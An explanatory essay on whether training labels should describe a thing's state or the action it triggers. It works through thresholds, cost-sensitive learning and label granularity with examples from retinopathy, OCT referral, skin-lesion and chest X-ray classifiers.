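# Training labels defined by the action they trigger or by what the thing is

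## What a training label can stand for

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to make predictions from labeled examples. Each example pairs an input, such as a photograph or a patient's record, with a label, which is the answer the program should learn to give. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes two steps. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to minimize the loss, which measures the mismatch between the model's predictions and the training labels. In testing, researchers try the trained model on fresh examples from the same source. A model that does well on those examples generalizes. ImageNet, the dataset behind much of the progress in image recognition in the 2010s, pairs pictures with labels. Its best-known subset holds roughly a million images in 1,000 classes, and each label is a noun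 for an object in the picture.

Many models output a predicted probability, a number between 0 and 1, rather than the bare label. A model is calibrated if the label applies to about 30% of the cases it scores at 0.3, and likewise for every other score. The probability is always the probability of the label, whatever the label is. A model trained on photographs marked "dog" estimates the chance that a photograph shows a dog, while one trained on a bank's past approvals estimates the chance that the bank would have approved an application. The training procedure is the same in both cases because the algorithm uses the labels only as a column of values.

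Suppose a grocer wants to train a camera to watch her bananas and has to label the photographs. She could mark each one "green", "ripe", "overripe" or "rotten". These are state labels, also called "ontologically faithful" labels, and they describe what is there regardless of what anyone will do about it. Or she could mark each photograph "leave" or "remove", which is an action label. If she works out the ripeness first and applies a rule, such as "remove if overripe or rotten", the label is a prescribed action. If she looks up which bananas her clerks took off the shelf last year, it is a recorded action. If she shows the photograph to an employee and asks "would you take this off the shelf?", it is a judged action.

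All of these can disagree about the same banana. A clerk who was short of stock may have left an overripe one out, and an employee with a photograph and no customers waiting may be stricter than either the clerk or the rule. What separates them from the state label is that each has a decision context folded into it: the available actions, the costs of errors, the rule that links states to actions, and the people or systems that act. (Reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a numerical reward, has a parallel choice between scoring an outcome and scoring a move by how it compares with the other moves open to the agent.)

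A state label can still be wrong, as when a doctor misreads a scan and labels it "moderate disease". Obermeyer (2023), in slides on predicting acute coronary syndrome, also objects to training on doctors' readings, because the model learns to automate human judgment, including its errors. He would rather train on what a test finds, in this case whether the coronary arteries are blocked. His objection is to the source of the label, which is a separate matter from what the label describes.

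### From a probability to a decision

A model of states does not settle what to do. For that, someone has to pick a threshold, the predicted probability above which the action is taken. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, derive the best one in a few lines. Let p be the probability that a patient has the disease, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Referring the patient then costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average, and not referring costs p × C_FN. Referral is the better choice when the first quantity is no larger than the second, which rearranges to p ≥ t, where

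t = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 4 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold t is 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. If a miss is 19 times as bad, t falls to 1/(1 + 19), or 0.05. A patient whose probability is 0.1 goes home under the first threshold and gets a referral under the second, without retraining the model.

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, the standard source for this rule, recommends that division of labour for the common methods he examines. He advises learning from the training data as given, then working out decisions from the probabilities and the costs. In his credit-card example, a bank can use one model of fraud for purchases of different sizes, with a different threshold for each. Refusing a fraudulent purchase brings the bank a benefit of $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 in annoyance, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount,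 and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 purchase once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, and a $50 purchase only above about 23%.

This works only as well as the probabilities do. Elkan notes that one common family of models, naive Bayes classifiers, pushes its estimates too close to 0 or 1 while still tending to rank cases in the right order. For such models Ling and Sheng describe a workaround, which is to forget the formula and search for the threshold that costs least on training cases held back for the purpose. (One can also write the costs of errors into the training loss, so that they shape the model from the start.)

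The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is, which may be unknown when a model is built, so researchers often report a measure that needs no threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. But models with the same AUROC can perform very differently once a threshold is set. Hardt and Recht plot two such models. When false alarms are limited to 10% of the negative cases, one model catches up to 80% of the positives and the other only 50%. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) add in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* that the popular measures also rest on assumptions about how bad each error is. Accuracy, the share of correct answers, treats a false alarm and a miss as equally bad. For a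 calibrated model, AUROC averages over thresholds distributed like the model's own scores, a distribution no decision-maker chose.

AUROC also complicates comparisons between kinds of label, because it measures agreement with whatever label the testers used. A score of 0.95 against "the doctor referred this patient" means the model is good at identifying which patients doctors refer. Measuring how well it finds disease requires testing it against a different label.

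### Two patients with the same score

Moving a threshold deals with a change in costs. It does not deal with everything, and a small example shows where it stops. Suppose a disease has a mild and a severe form, and the evidence on two patients supports these probabilities:

| | Healthy | Mild | Severe | "Refer if mild or severe" | "Refer only if severe" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
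| Patient B | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

A well-calibrated model that learned from the prescribed action "refer if mild or severe" gives both patients a probability of 0.9. If the clinic runs short of specialists and decides to refer only severe cases, the correct probabilities become 0.1 for patient A and 0.8 for patient B. But the model still gives both the same output, so any threshold refers both or neither. A model that learned the three states needs no retraining, because the clinic can use the probability of the severe state alone.

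The example shows only that the model's output fails to separate patient A from patient B. Its representation, meaning the internal features that it computes from the input and bases its output on, may well still separate them, in which case a modest number of new labels could be enough to recover the distinction. A state label can also fail in the same way. If the clinic had labelled its patients "diseased" or "healthy", which is a good description of their state, both patients would again score 0.9. The three-way label avoids this because it happens to keep the distinction the new rule needs, but a label-maker cannot foresee every rule.

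The shortage of specialists is one of three kinds of change that can overtake a label. The costs of errors can change, as when a miss goes from 4 to 19 times as costly as a false alarm. The rule from states to actions can change, as at the clinic. Or the people who produce the recorded actions can change, because the hospital hires new staff or the model moves to another hospital. The labels fare differently:

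| Label | Costs of errors change | Rule changes | People who act change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Survives: move the threshold | Survives if the states are fine enough | Survives |
| Prescribed action | Survives if all misses cost the same | Fails: recompute the labels and retrain | Survives |
| Recorded action | Mostly fails | Fails | Fails |
| Judged action | Mostly fails | Fails | Survives new staff, but not a new standard of judgment |

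The entries that look odd are probably the ones about recorded and judged actions when only the costs change. Why not just move the threshold again? Because whoever made the original decisions had already applied one. Imagine doctors who refer every patient whose risk is 0.2 or more and nobody else. A model that learns from their referrals gives a score near 0 to a patient with a risk of 0.15, and also to a patient with a risk of 0.01. When the best threshold drops to 0.05, the first of these patients should get a referral and the second should not, and the model has no way to tell them apart. (Real doctors are less consistent than this, and their inconsistency helps a little: if they refer patients at 0.15 now and then, some of the ordering leaks into the data.)

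A prescribed action avoids that problem because its probability is still the probability of a state, "mild or severe". The label still works when the clinic changes how heavily it weighs errors, as long as it gives every missed case the same weight. If missing a severe case comes to matter more while missing a mild one does not, the clinic again faces the problem of patients A and B. It can then recompute its labels overnight and retrain if it kept the grades behind them, but if it stored only "refer" and "don't refer", it has to grade the images again.

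There is good evidence that a label recording an action depends partly on who acts. In *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2022), Mullainathan and Obermeyer found that doctors test for heart attack both too much and too little, which suggests errors of judgment more than bad incentives. Part of their evidence is that the amount of testing varies from one shift to the next. The label "was tested" therefore reflects both the patient and who was on duty, and a model trained on it learns both. In an earlier paper, *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?* (2017), they warned that algorithms built on health data can reproduce such errors and even magnify them.

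State labels also depend partly on people's decisions. If test results exist only for patients whom a doctor chose to test, the doctor's habits determine which patients' states are recorded. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Each result still describes the patient, but the dataset over-represents the kind of patient doctors worry about.

### The case for labelling the action

Despite these objections, there is a serious argument for action labels. Its best-known statement comes from Vladimir Vapnik, a founder of statistical learning theory, who writes in *The Nature of Statistical Learning Theory* (1999) that when information is limited, one should try to "avoid solving a more general problem as an intermediate step". If the clinic will only ever refer or not refer, telling mild from severe is extra work, and a model with few examples may use them to learn a distinction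 that nobody needs.

Vapnik illustrates the extra work with an example in which each case consists of n measurements and the two classes follow bell-shaped (normal) distributions. Estimating both distributions in full and then deriving the boundary between them gives a curved boundary with n(n + 3)/2 coefficients, while a straight boundary needs only n. With 100 measurements, that is 5,150 coefficients instead of 100. Vapnik reports that estimating the full distributions first seldom succeeds in practice when there are many measurements.

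It is less clear how much of this carries over to labels. Vapnik was warning against estimating densities, which means modelling how the inputs themselves are distributed. That is a vastly more general problem than grading a disease in three steps instead of two. The evidence is mixed even for density estimation. *Learning to Predict Combinatorial Structures* (2009) cites the principle as the usual justification for direct methods, then reports a study by Ng and Jordan. The study found that direct methods eventually reach a lower error, but methods that model the data first reach their own, higher final error sooner. They therefore do better when labels are scarce, although scarcity was supposed to be the reason for using direct methods.

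*Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) concedes that following Vapnik's maxim is the surest way to find one specific relationship, but still argues for curiosity, because a system that has learned the shapes of eyebrows and nostrils will find faces more easily. By the same reasoning, learning what separates mild disease from severe disease might help a system tell either from health, though experiments would have to test this.

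The saving in labour is easier to establish, at least for recorded actions. An organisation already has those labels in its files, while a proper set of expert labels may need several qualified people to assess each case. A judged action also saves some labour, since the annotator answers one question instead of filling in a description. A prescribed action saves none, because someone has to determine the state before applying the rule.

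Recorded actions can also hold knowledge that is missing from the official outcome. In *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) studied a child-maltreatment hotline where call workers decide which reports warrant a home visit. The model in use predicts whether a child will end up in foster care. Many at-risk children never do, because other help works for them, so a model with that target underestimates their risk. The researchers found cases that the call workers treated as high-risk and the foster-care label missed. They then trained a model on the workers' decisions wherever the workers seemed to agree with one another, and on the official outcome everywhere else. This made the model significantly more precise on the cases the official label had missed.

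The paper acknowledges that experts may agree because they share a mistake or a prejudice, and that the data alone cannot rule this out. Foster-care placement is also an action taken by an agency, so the two competing labels at the hotline both recorded actions, though placement had come to be treated as a fact about the child.

### Drawing categories to suit a purpose

The engineering question raises the older question of whether anything is wrong with classifying things by what one wants to do with them. Two essays from the rationalist community, an online circle of writers on reasoning and AI, debate this using an imaginary factory. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Disguised Queries*, workers sort blue egg-shaped "bleggs" into one bin and red cubes, "rubes", into another. The sorting is meant to separate two metals, since nearly all bleggs contain vanadium and rubes contain palladium. But about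 2% of bleggs contain palladium, and a worker who knows that an object is one of these will put it in the rube bin. Is it then a rube? Bleggs also glow in the dark, and those with palladium glow just as often as the rest, so anyone guessing whether this object glows should still treat it as a blegg. Yudkowsky concludes that "is it a blegg?" stands in for different questions on different occasions, and that once those are answered, nothing remains to be asked.

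Zack Davis's *Unnatural Categories Are Optimized for Deception* disputes the conclusion some readers drew from this, that if no boundary is the true one, it can be drawn wherever the consequences are best. It argues that a category is a compressed prediction, and that some compressions are measurably worse than others. For a number chosen at random from 1 to 8, the best guess has an expected squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces that to 5, while learning whether it is in the lower or upper half reduces it to 1.25. Both hints carry one bit of information, but only the second is much use to someone who needs to know roughly how big the number is. Davis then imagines an engineer at the factory who has a stake in the supplier, which earns $2 for every object the software reports as a blegg and $1 for every rube. The engineer stretches the boundary of "blegg",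 which serves the engineer's purpose by misleading everyone else who relies on the word.

Davis accepts that our values may determine which features matter and how much, with the category's boundary then depending on the data. For example, "poison" is a coherent category for anyone who cares about human health, but much less so for a chemist with no interest in people. By this test, "refer" is a respectable category because it groups mild and severe disease that, for the moment, call for the same response.

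A label that names an action causes problems when a second system has to use it. In Davis's factory, the message "blegg" goes to a robot arm, which only has to choose a bin, and to a machine that extracts the ore and has to set its drill. Both can infer what they need from that word. An instruction such as "left bin" would be enough for the arm but would provide very little information for setting the drill.

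People use categories for more than prediction, and Davis's argument seems weaker for those other uses. The age of majority marks no natural break in human development, but it helps everyone to use the same line. Referral guidelines and the written rules of an online platform are partly like that. Even so, if the legislature moves the line from 18 to 21, a dataset will remain usable only if it records people's ages rather than just "adult" or "minor".

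## Eye and skin images: labelling the disease or the referral

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Doctors can treat this damage, called diabetic retinopathy, if they catch it early, but otherwise it can cause irreversible blindness. Google Research's *Deep Learning for Detection of Diabetic Eye Disease* points out that many of the places where diabetes is common lack specialists who can detect the disease. It is a useful case for comparing the two kinds of label because ophthalmologists have a standard scale for describing the disease and a standard rule for acting on it, and Google trained a well-known system on each.

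The International Clinical Diabetic Retinopathy scale has five grades: none, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative. In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) call an image "referable" if it shows moderate or worse retinopathy, referable macular edema (swelling at the centre of the retina), or both. The threshold is moderate because most guidelines change the recommended care at that grade. Patients with no retinopathy or a mild form come back in a year, and those with a moderate form in six months. Those with severe or worse disease should see an ophthalmologist within a few weeks to months. "Referable" is therefore defined by a prescribed action, but rather loosely, since it groups the six-month patients with those who need a specialist soon.

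### Moving the referral line

Gulshan and colleagues had 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees grade 128,175 photographs, three to seven times each. The graders recorded all five grades of retinopathy, but the network learned yes-or-no labels for whether the retinopathy was moderate or worse, whether it was severe or worse, whether there was referable macular edema, and whether the image was good enough to grade. For referable disease, it reached an AUROC of 0.991 on one test set and 0.990 on another. At a strict threshold, it caught 90.3% of the referable images in the larger test set and raised false alarms on 1.9% of the others. At a more lenient threshold, it caught 97.5%, with false alarms on 6.6%. A health service that wanted to miss fewer cases could change the threshold without changing the network.

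Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017), in *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, trained a successor on the five grades. It outputs a probability for each grade. The software then checks these probabilities against separate thresholds, starting with proliferative disease and moving down through severe, moderate and mild. The image is assigned the first grade whose probability passes its threshold, or counts as free of retinopathy if none does.

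Now suppose the health service moves the referral line itself:

| New rule | Network of Gulshan and colleagues | Network of Krause and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Refer if mild or worse | Retrain on the stored grades | Use the predicted grade |
| Refer if severe or worse | Use the separate output for this cut-off | Use the predicted grade |
| Refer only if proliferative | Retrain on the stored grades | Use the predicted grade |
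| Redefine referable macular edema | Look at images again and retrain | Look at images again and retrain |

The older network's designers gave it two cut-offs for retinopathy, so it shows more about severity than a single yes-or-no output would. But it has no output for mild disease, or for proliferative disease alone.

The newer network's results show how many images the same trained network would flag under different referral rules. Krause and colleagues published its grades for 1,813 images beside those of three retina specialists, who had discussed every disagreement until they reached a consensus. Referring at mild or above flags 447 images, including 325 of the 335 that the specialists graded mild or above. Referring at moderate or above flags 327, including 204 of the 210 that the specialists placed in that range. Referring only at severe or above flags 109, including 64 of the 66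 severe and proliferative cases.

The table includes the last row because both networks learned macular edema as a yes-or-no label. Under the standard rule, the label is "yes" if there are hard exudates (fatty deposits) within one disc diameter of the macula, the central part of the retina. A disc diameter is the width of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. During the study by Krause and colleagues, some of the specialists turned out to be using two disc diameters. A "yes" under the wider rule does not show whether the narrower rule is also met, so the specialists had to reassess every image that might contain referable edema. If they had recorded the distance, they could have applied either rule.

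Measured against the specialists' consensus, the AUROC for moderate or worse disease rose from 0.942 with the older model to 0.986 with the newer one. Besides using the five grades, Krause and colleagues enlarged the training set to more than 1.6 million images, moved to a newer network design and raised the resolution from 299 to 779 pixels a side. Raising the resolution alone increased the older model's AUROC to 0.960, and no experiment in the paper separates the grades' contribution to the remaining gain from that of the other changes.

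Grades also cause disagreement. The specialists often differed over whether a dot was a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a blood vessel) or a haemorrhage, which decides between a mild and a moderate grade if the image shows nothing else. Asking an ophthalmologist only whether to refer the patient does not avoid the problem, because the ophthalmologist would have the same doubt about the dot.

Both of these are research systems from about a decade ago, and commercial products have since reached clinics. IDx-DR, which the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2018, reports whether a patient has more than mild retinopathy, which is also a threshold for referral. A system with that output could have been trained on either kind of label, so a hospital that expects its rules to change would have to ask the manufacturer which kind was used.

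### A tissue map between the scan and the referral

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system that uses both kinds of label. The system, developed by DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, takes an optical coherence tomography (OCT) scan, a three-dimensional image of the retina made with near-infrared light. A segmentation network assigns every point in the scan to one of 15 classes of tissue, abnormality or image fault. A classification network then uses only the resulting map to suggest one of four referrals (urgent, semi-urgent, routine or observation only) and to estimate the probability of each of ten further findings.

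The tissue map depends on detailed state labels, which take a lot of expert labour. Ophthalmologists outlined the tissues by hand in 877 scans, and kept the work manageable by marking only about three of the 128 slices in each. The referral is a prescribed action. Staff diagnosed the patients in 14,884 scans, and a table linked more than 50 diagnoses to the four levels of urgency used at Moorfields. If a patient had several conditions, the most urgent one determined the referral.

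The system suggested the wrong referral for 5.5% of 997 new patients. The best two of eight human experts, working from the same scans without the patients' notes, got 6.7% and 6.8% wrong. De Fauw and colleagues also trained a network to predict the referral directly from the scan, without a tissue map, and its error rate was also 5.5%. So the map did not improve accuracy on the scanner that supplied the training data.

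Having separate networks for segmentation and classification proved useful when the team tested scans from another manufacturer's machine. The error rate rose to 46.6% because the segmentation network marked areas of unfamiliar contrast as extra layers of retina. Ophthalmologists then outlined tissues on 527 slices from 152 of the new scans, and the team retrained the segmentation network on old and new scans together. They left the classification network unchanged and gave it no new referral labels. The error rate fell to 3.4%, or 4 patients out of 116. In a small trial of 61 scans from a third type of scanner, retraining with six hand-segmented scans reduced the error rate from 16.4% to 9.8%.

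A test on 116 patients is small, but a drop from 46.6% to 3.4% is far too large to be luck. The weak point is that the team tested the network that had no tissue map only on the original scanner, so the study does not show how well that network would have adapted to another scanner given 152 new referral labels.

Still, the result suggests using tissue labels to train the part of the system that reads the scan, since a tissue's appearance depends on the scanner. Referral labels would then train the part that comes after, because hospitals differ in what they count as urgent. A hospital with different triage rules could retrain the classification network without outlining tissues on any new slices. De Fauw and colleagues expect the system to carry over to such hospitals, though they tested a change of scanner, not a change of triage rules.

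They did test a change in how errors were weighted. Clinicians assigned penalty points to each kind of wrong referral. For a patient with abnormal blood vessels growing under the retina, each point represented roughly a week of lost treatment time, up to 100 points for a patient the clinic would never call back. The team then rescaled the four referral probabilities to minimize the penalty, which improved the score without retraining either network.

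The tissue map holds only one label per point, and the paper warns that this may leave out information needed for other diagnoses, such as signs of inflammation that vary by degree. A classification network that reads only the map cannot recover anything the map omits.

### Learning more diseases than the decision needs

For the eye systems, the labels either have no effect on accuracy or have one that cannot be isolated. Skin lesions allow a cleaner comparison. Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues assembled 129,450 images covering 2,032 diseases, which dermatologists had arranged in a tree (*Dermatologist-level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks*, 2017). The top level has three groups: benign lesions, malignant lesions, and conditions that are not growths. The next level has nine groups, each containing diseases with similar treatment plans.

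Many of the 2,032 diseases had too few images to learn from. An algorithm therefore started at the top of the tree and kept splitting any group with 1,000 images or more into its branches, which produced 757 training classes. To find the probability that a lesion is malignant, the software adds up the probabilities of all the malignant classes. The researchers also trained the network directly on the three groups and on the nine, and compared the accuracy:

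| | Three groups | Nine groups |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on the groups themselves | 69.4% | 48.9% |
| Network trained on 757 classes, then summed | 72.1% | 55.4% |
| Two dermatologists | 65.6% and 66.0% | 53.3% and 55.0% |

In the nine-way test, the network trained only on the groups did worse than both dermatologists, while the one trained on the finer classes about matched them. The gain in the three-way test is more modest, since each figure for the networks varied by about a point between repetitions. Most of the labels also came from dermatologists looking at pictures rather than from biopsies. The nine groups only roughly approximate action labels. The paper describes the diseases in each group as sharing treatment plans in one place and causes in another, so the experiment mainly compares fine labels with coarse ones.

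Esteva and colleagues came closer to addressing the difference between states and actions when they tested dermatologists. They showed at least 21 dermatologists images of lesions with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses and asked them to choose an action, either to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. In a separate analysis they asked whether the lesion was malignant or benign, which they call a somewhat unnatural question because the clinic only has to decide whether to act. The results were similar, with the network ahead of the average dermatologist on both questions, even though a careful doctor might answer them differently by choosing to biopsy a lesion that is probably harmless.

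### What coarse labels leave out of the network

A network sorts lesions into groups better after learning distinctions that don't affect the grouping. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation using cats and dogs. Most pictures of cats contain features that all cats share, while each breed has its own marks that appear in only a small fraction of the pictures. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs can get nearly every picture right from the shared features, so training does little to teach it the rare ones. It then fails on the occasional picture where the shared features are hidden and only the breed's marks would help. If the labels name the breeds, those marks are as common within their class as the shared features, and the network has to learn them.

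Hong and colleagues prove a version of this for a simple two-layer network. They deliberately exaggerate the effect by training only on easy images, which contain both kinds of feature. With coarse labels, the network learns to classify easy images almost perfectly, but its chance of error on hard images, which lack the shared feature, stays well above zero for any practical length of training. With fine labels, the error becomes tiny on both easy and hard images.

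Their experiments support this. They took ImageNet21k, which has about ten times as many images as the ordinary 1,000-class ImageNet, and relabelled it at different levels of detail. They trained a network on each version and then trained it further on the ordinary 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 82.5% when the first stage used 21,843 classes, 80.3% with 2,281, 77.5% with 519 and 72.8% with 38. Training on the smaller dataset alone gave 77.9%, so the additional images no longer helped once their labels were coarse enough.

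Coarse labels can also affect what a network retains for later use. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) describes neural collapse, a pattern that Papyan and colleagues reported and named in 2020. As training continues, the network's internal features for the training images in each class cluster around their average, until the spread within a class is tiny compared with the distance between classes. If a network trained on the label "referable" collapsed completely, it would represent a moderate case and a proliferative one almost identically, and a few new labels would not be enough to distinguish them. Networks often stop short of complete collapse. Gulshan and colleagues, for instance, ended training early, when performance on a separate set of images peaked.

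*Neural Collapse* (2022), a review of the theory, reports a more reassuring result. If a network has trained on many classes with plenty of images in each, collapse goes along with small errors on new classes learned from a few examples. But this assumes that the new classes come from the same pool as the old ones, as a new species of bird might after a hundred others, so it gives little reassurance to a clinic that wants to split a class it has already merged.

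Researchers have studied that harder task by training a network on coarse labels and then giving it a handful of fine ones. *Twofold Debiasing Enhances Fine-Grained Learning with Coarse Labels* (2025) warns that the features learned in the coarse stage may fail to separate the subclasses, so that the classifier does poorly even when the fine labels are correct. The usual remedy is to add training without labels, in which the network learns to tell individual images apart. *Bringing Generative Learning to Representation Learning* (2025) instead uses an unlabelled stage that sorts images into more groups than there are labels, and a labelled stage that merges them. Within the single category "horse", the unlabelled stage separated close views of the head and neck from whole horses, many of them with riders. The label "horse" would have hidden this difference, but the difference is mostly one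 of viewpoint, so a clinic would need to check whether the groups found in its own images had anything to do with severity.

### Where fine labels did not help

Hong and colleagues also trained networks on iNaturalist photographs of living things, where the final task was to sort them into 11 broad groups. Error fell as the training labels became finer, then rose again when they became too fine. Dividing the images into random classes worked worse than any other scheme they tried. Evidently, subdivisions need to be meaningful and relevant to the final task.

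Pirovano, Milanesio and colleagues (2025), in *The Advantage of Fine-Grained Training*, examined when finer labels improve results. They merged sets of eight classes into two groups each and compared networks trained on the eight classes with networks trained on the two groups. On images of handwritten Japanese characters, training on eight classes gave better results when there were few training images and worse results when there were many. Networks with more adjustable parameters gained more from fine labels. Where fine labels gave worse results, accuracy was also lower on the training images, which suggests that these small networks had difficulty learning so many distinctions at once.

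The other factor was whether the fine distinctions help with the coarse one. A network can tell animals from vehicles without distinguishing cats from dogs, and training on the four classes cat, dog, car and truck never beat training on the two groups. When Pirovano and colleagues instead grouped cats with trucks and dogs with cars, the network had to separate cats from dogs, and training on four classes was consistently better. They call the amount of unnecessary boundary "boundary redundancy", but found no general way to measure it.

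This probably helps to explain the difference between skin and eyes. A melanoma can look very much like a harmless mole, so a network that separates malignant from benign lesions has to learn fine distinctions anyway. The grades of retinopathy form a sequence, and a referral line at moderate uses only one of the boundaries between them. Learning to separate severe from proliferative disease may therefore add little accuracy at that line. If so, the main reason to train on all five grades is that the line may move. (The networks in these experiments were very small, with a few dozen hidden units at most, and nobody should read a precise forecast for a medical system off them.)

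Mehta and Bonner (2026) report a surprising result in favour of coarse labels in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*. They divided the ImageNet pictures into between 2 and 64 broad categories, trained networks from scratch on each set of categories, and compared the networks' representations with recordings from human and macaque brains. Networks trained with as few as eight categories matched the recordings at least as well as those trained with the usual 1,000. The networks with coarse labels also agreed better with people's judgments of which objects look alike than any other model in the study, including much larger ones.

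That test measures resemblance to human vision, and a network could do well on it while confusing moderate with severe retinopathy. The categories were also not arbitrary. In the main experiments, Mehta and Bonner derived them from the representations of networks already trained on rich data. They saw similar trends with broad categories taken from a dictionary-like hierarchy of nouns, but when they divided the pictures by raw pixel values, the resemblance to brain activity was weak. So a few well-chosen categories can organise a representation well, but they may not preserve the distinctions that a later decision will need.

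A hospital may end up with both kinds of label, for example if it combines its own graded images with those of a partner that recorded only "referable". *Arbor* (2026) points out that if a fine class never appears under its own name in such a mixture, a standard classifier assigns its images to a neighbouring class that does. If all the proliferative cases came from the partner, the network would tend to classify them as moderate or severe. The paper's method adds a placeholder class for whatever the fine labels leave out. On a difficult set of wildlife photographs, it raised accuracy on such unnamed classes from 46% to 68%, but it also more often gave only the broad group as its answer.

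## Chest X-rays and power scheduling: putting the cost of errors into training

In the eye and skin systems, the decision shaped the labels or a threshold applied after training. It can also shape the loss that training minimizes. For example, a hospital can keep the state label "pneumonia" and use a loss that counts each missed case 99 times as heavily as a false alarm.

This differs from an action label because the images are still labeled with the name of a disease, so another hospital with different priorities can train on them. But one hospital's view of how bad it is to miss a disease has shaped the network. As with the label "refer", this raises the question of whether a model should be trained with one decision in mind.

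Many engineers put the costs of errors into training, but Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) show in *Misaligned by Design* that the plausible premise behind this practice can be false. Under this "aligned learning premise", if a hospital will judge a network by a penalty that counts each miss 99 times, the network should train on that penalty.

### Pneumonia at 99 to 1

Autor and colleagues used the 91,324 images in a public collection of chest X-rays that had a single label, either one of 14 diseases or "no finding". They trained the same kind of network with two different losses. The first was cross-entropy, the ordinary loss for classifiers, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. The second multiplied cross-entropy by a weight 99 times as large for pneumonia images as for any others. They scaled the weights so that a network that based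 its predictions only on how common each disease was would start with the same loss either way.

The unweighted network then needed an adjustment, because its probabilities took no account of the costs. The adjustment multiplies each label's probability by its weight and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If there were only two labels, a patient with probability q of pneumonia would get the adjusted figure

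p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q)

The adjustment changes a predicted 1% chance of pneumonia to 50%. This agrees with the threshold formula from the first section, under which a 99-to-1 cost ratio justifies acting at 1% or above. Autor and colleagues prove that the adjusted figure is the prediction that minimizes the weighted loss, provided that q is the true probability. A network that learned perfectly would therefore produce the same final figure under either version.

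Real networks don't learn perfectly, and here the two versions gave different results. The researchers trained each one five times, for 40 epochs (passes through the training images), and measured the weighted loss on images held back for testing. For pneumonia, the network trained without the weights had the lower weighted loss at every epoch and in every run, even though the other network was trained to minimize that loss.

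The researchers repeated the comparison with three other lung and heart conditions, and then with a different kind of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In each CIFAR collection they put the extra weight on the class that the network found hardest. These are the average weighted losses over five runs, each taken at its best point in training:

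| Class weighted 99 to 1 | Weights used in training | Weights applied afterwards | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% |
| Infiltration (hazy patches in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% |
| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% |
| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% |

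In every row except infiltration, the worst run without weights beat the best run with them. Engineers also use weights to compensate for rare classes. When Autor and colleagues weighted each condition by the inverse of its frequency, applying the weights after training again did better than applying them during training, by 3.7%.

The final decisions improved less. The researchers scored the classifications by giving each correct one credit according to its weight. The score rose from 0.292 to 0.309 for pneumonia and from 0.988 to 0.989 for cats, but did not change for cardiomegaly or infiltration. A probability can become more accurate without crossing the threshold at which the decision changes. Three of the researchers had earlier tried a version with only two labels, pneumonia or no pneumonia, and found an effect that was statistically detectable but too small to matter much in practice.

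Elkan, whose credit-card example appeared in the first section, had expected that putting costs into training would make little difference, but the new result shows that it can do harm.

### Learning and choosing

Autor and colleagues explain this using ideas from the economics of incentives. A classifier has to learn how likely each label is and then choose a prediction based on what it has learned, and the same loss trains it to do both. The weights raise the predictions for pneumonia by the right amount, but they also change how much the loss falls when the network learns something new.

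Suppose a half-trained network gives every patient in a group the same prediction, and half of them have pneumonia. A feature in the X-rays that the network has not yet learned would split the group in half, with patients in one half having a 30% chance of pneumonia and those in the other a 70% chance. How much would the loss fall if the network learned this feature?

| | Best prediction before | Best predictions after | Fall in average loss |
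|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 0.30 and 0.70 | 0.041 |
| Pneumonia weighted 99 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.977 and 0.996 | 0.0017 |

(The two weights add up to 1 in both rows.) With equal weights, the new feature changes the predictions a lot and the loss drops noticeably. With the 99-to-1 weights, the best prediction is close to 1 with or without the feature, so the feature reduces the loss only about a twenty-fifth as much. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts the network's internal numbers in the direction that reduces the loss, and the smaller the reduction, the weaker the adjustment. In the extreme case where all the weight falls on pneumonia, the network can minimize its loss by predicting pneumonia for everyone, without using the X-ray at all. Multiplying every weight by ten would not help, because engineers would have to shrink the training steps to match.

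The theory has a gap, which Autor and colleagues partly acknowledge. Weighting weakens the push to learn at middling probabilities but can strengthen it at extreme ones. If a group with a 1% chance of pneumonia splits into subgroups with chances of 0.5% and 1.5%, the loss falls by nearly the same amount under both schemes. By the same arithmetic, it falls by 0.00066 with equal weights and 0.00068 with the 99-to-1 weights. Pneumonia accounts for only 0.3% of the training images, and presumably many patients have probabilities near the low end of the scale. The two-label version of the theory therefore doesn't obviously explain the pneumonia result, although the weights have more to distort when there are 15 labels.

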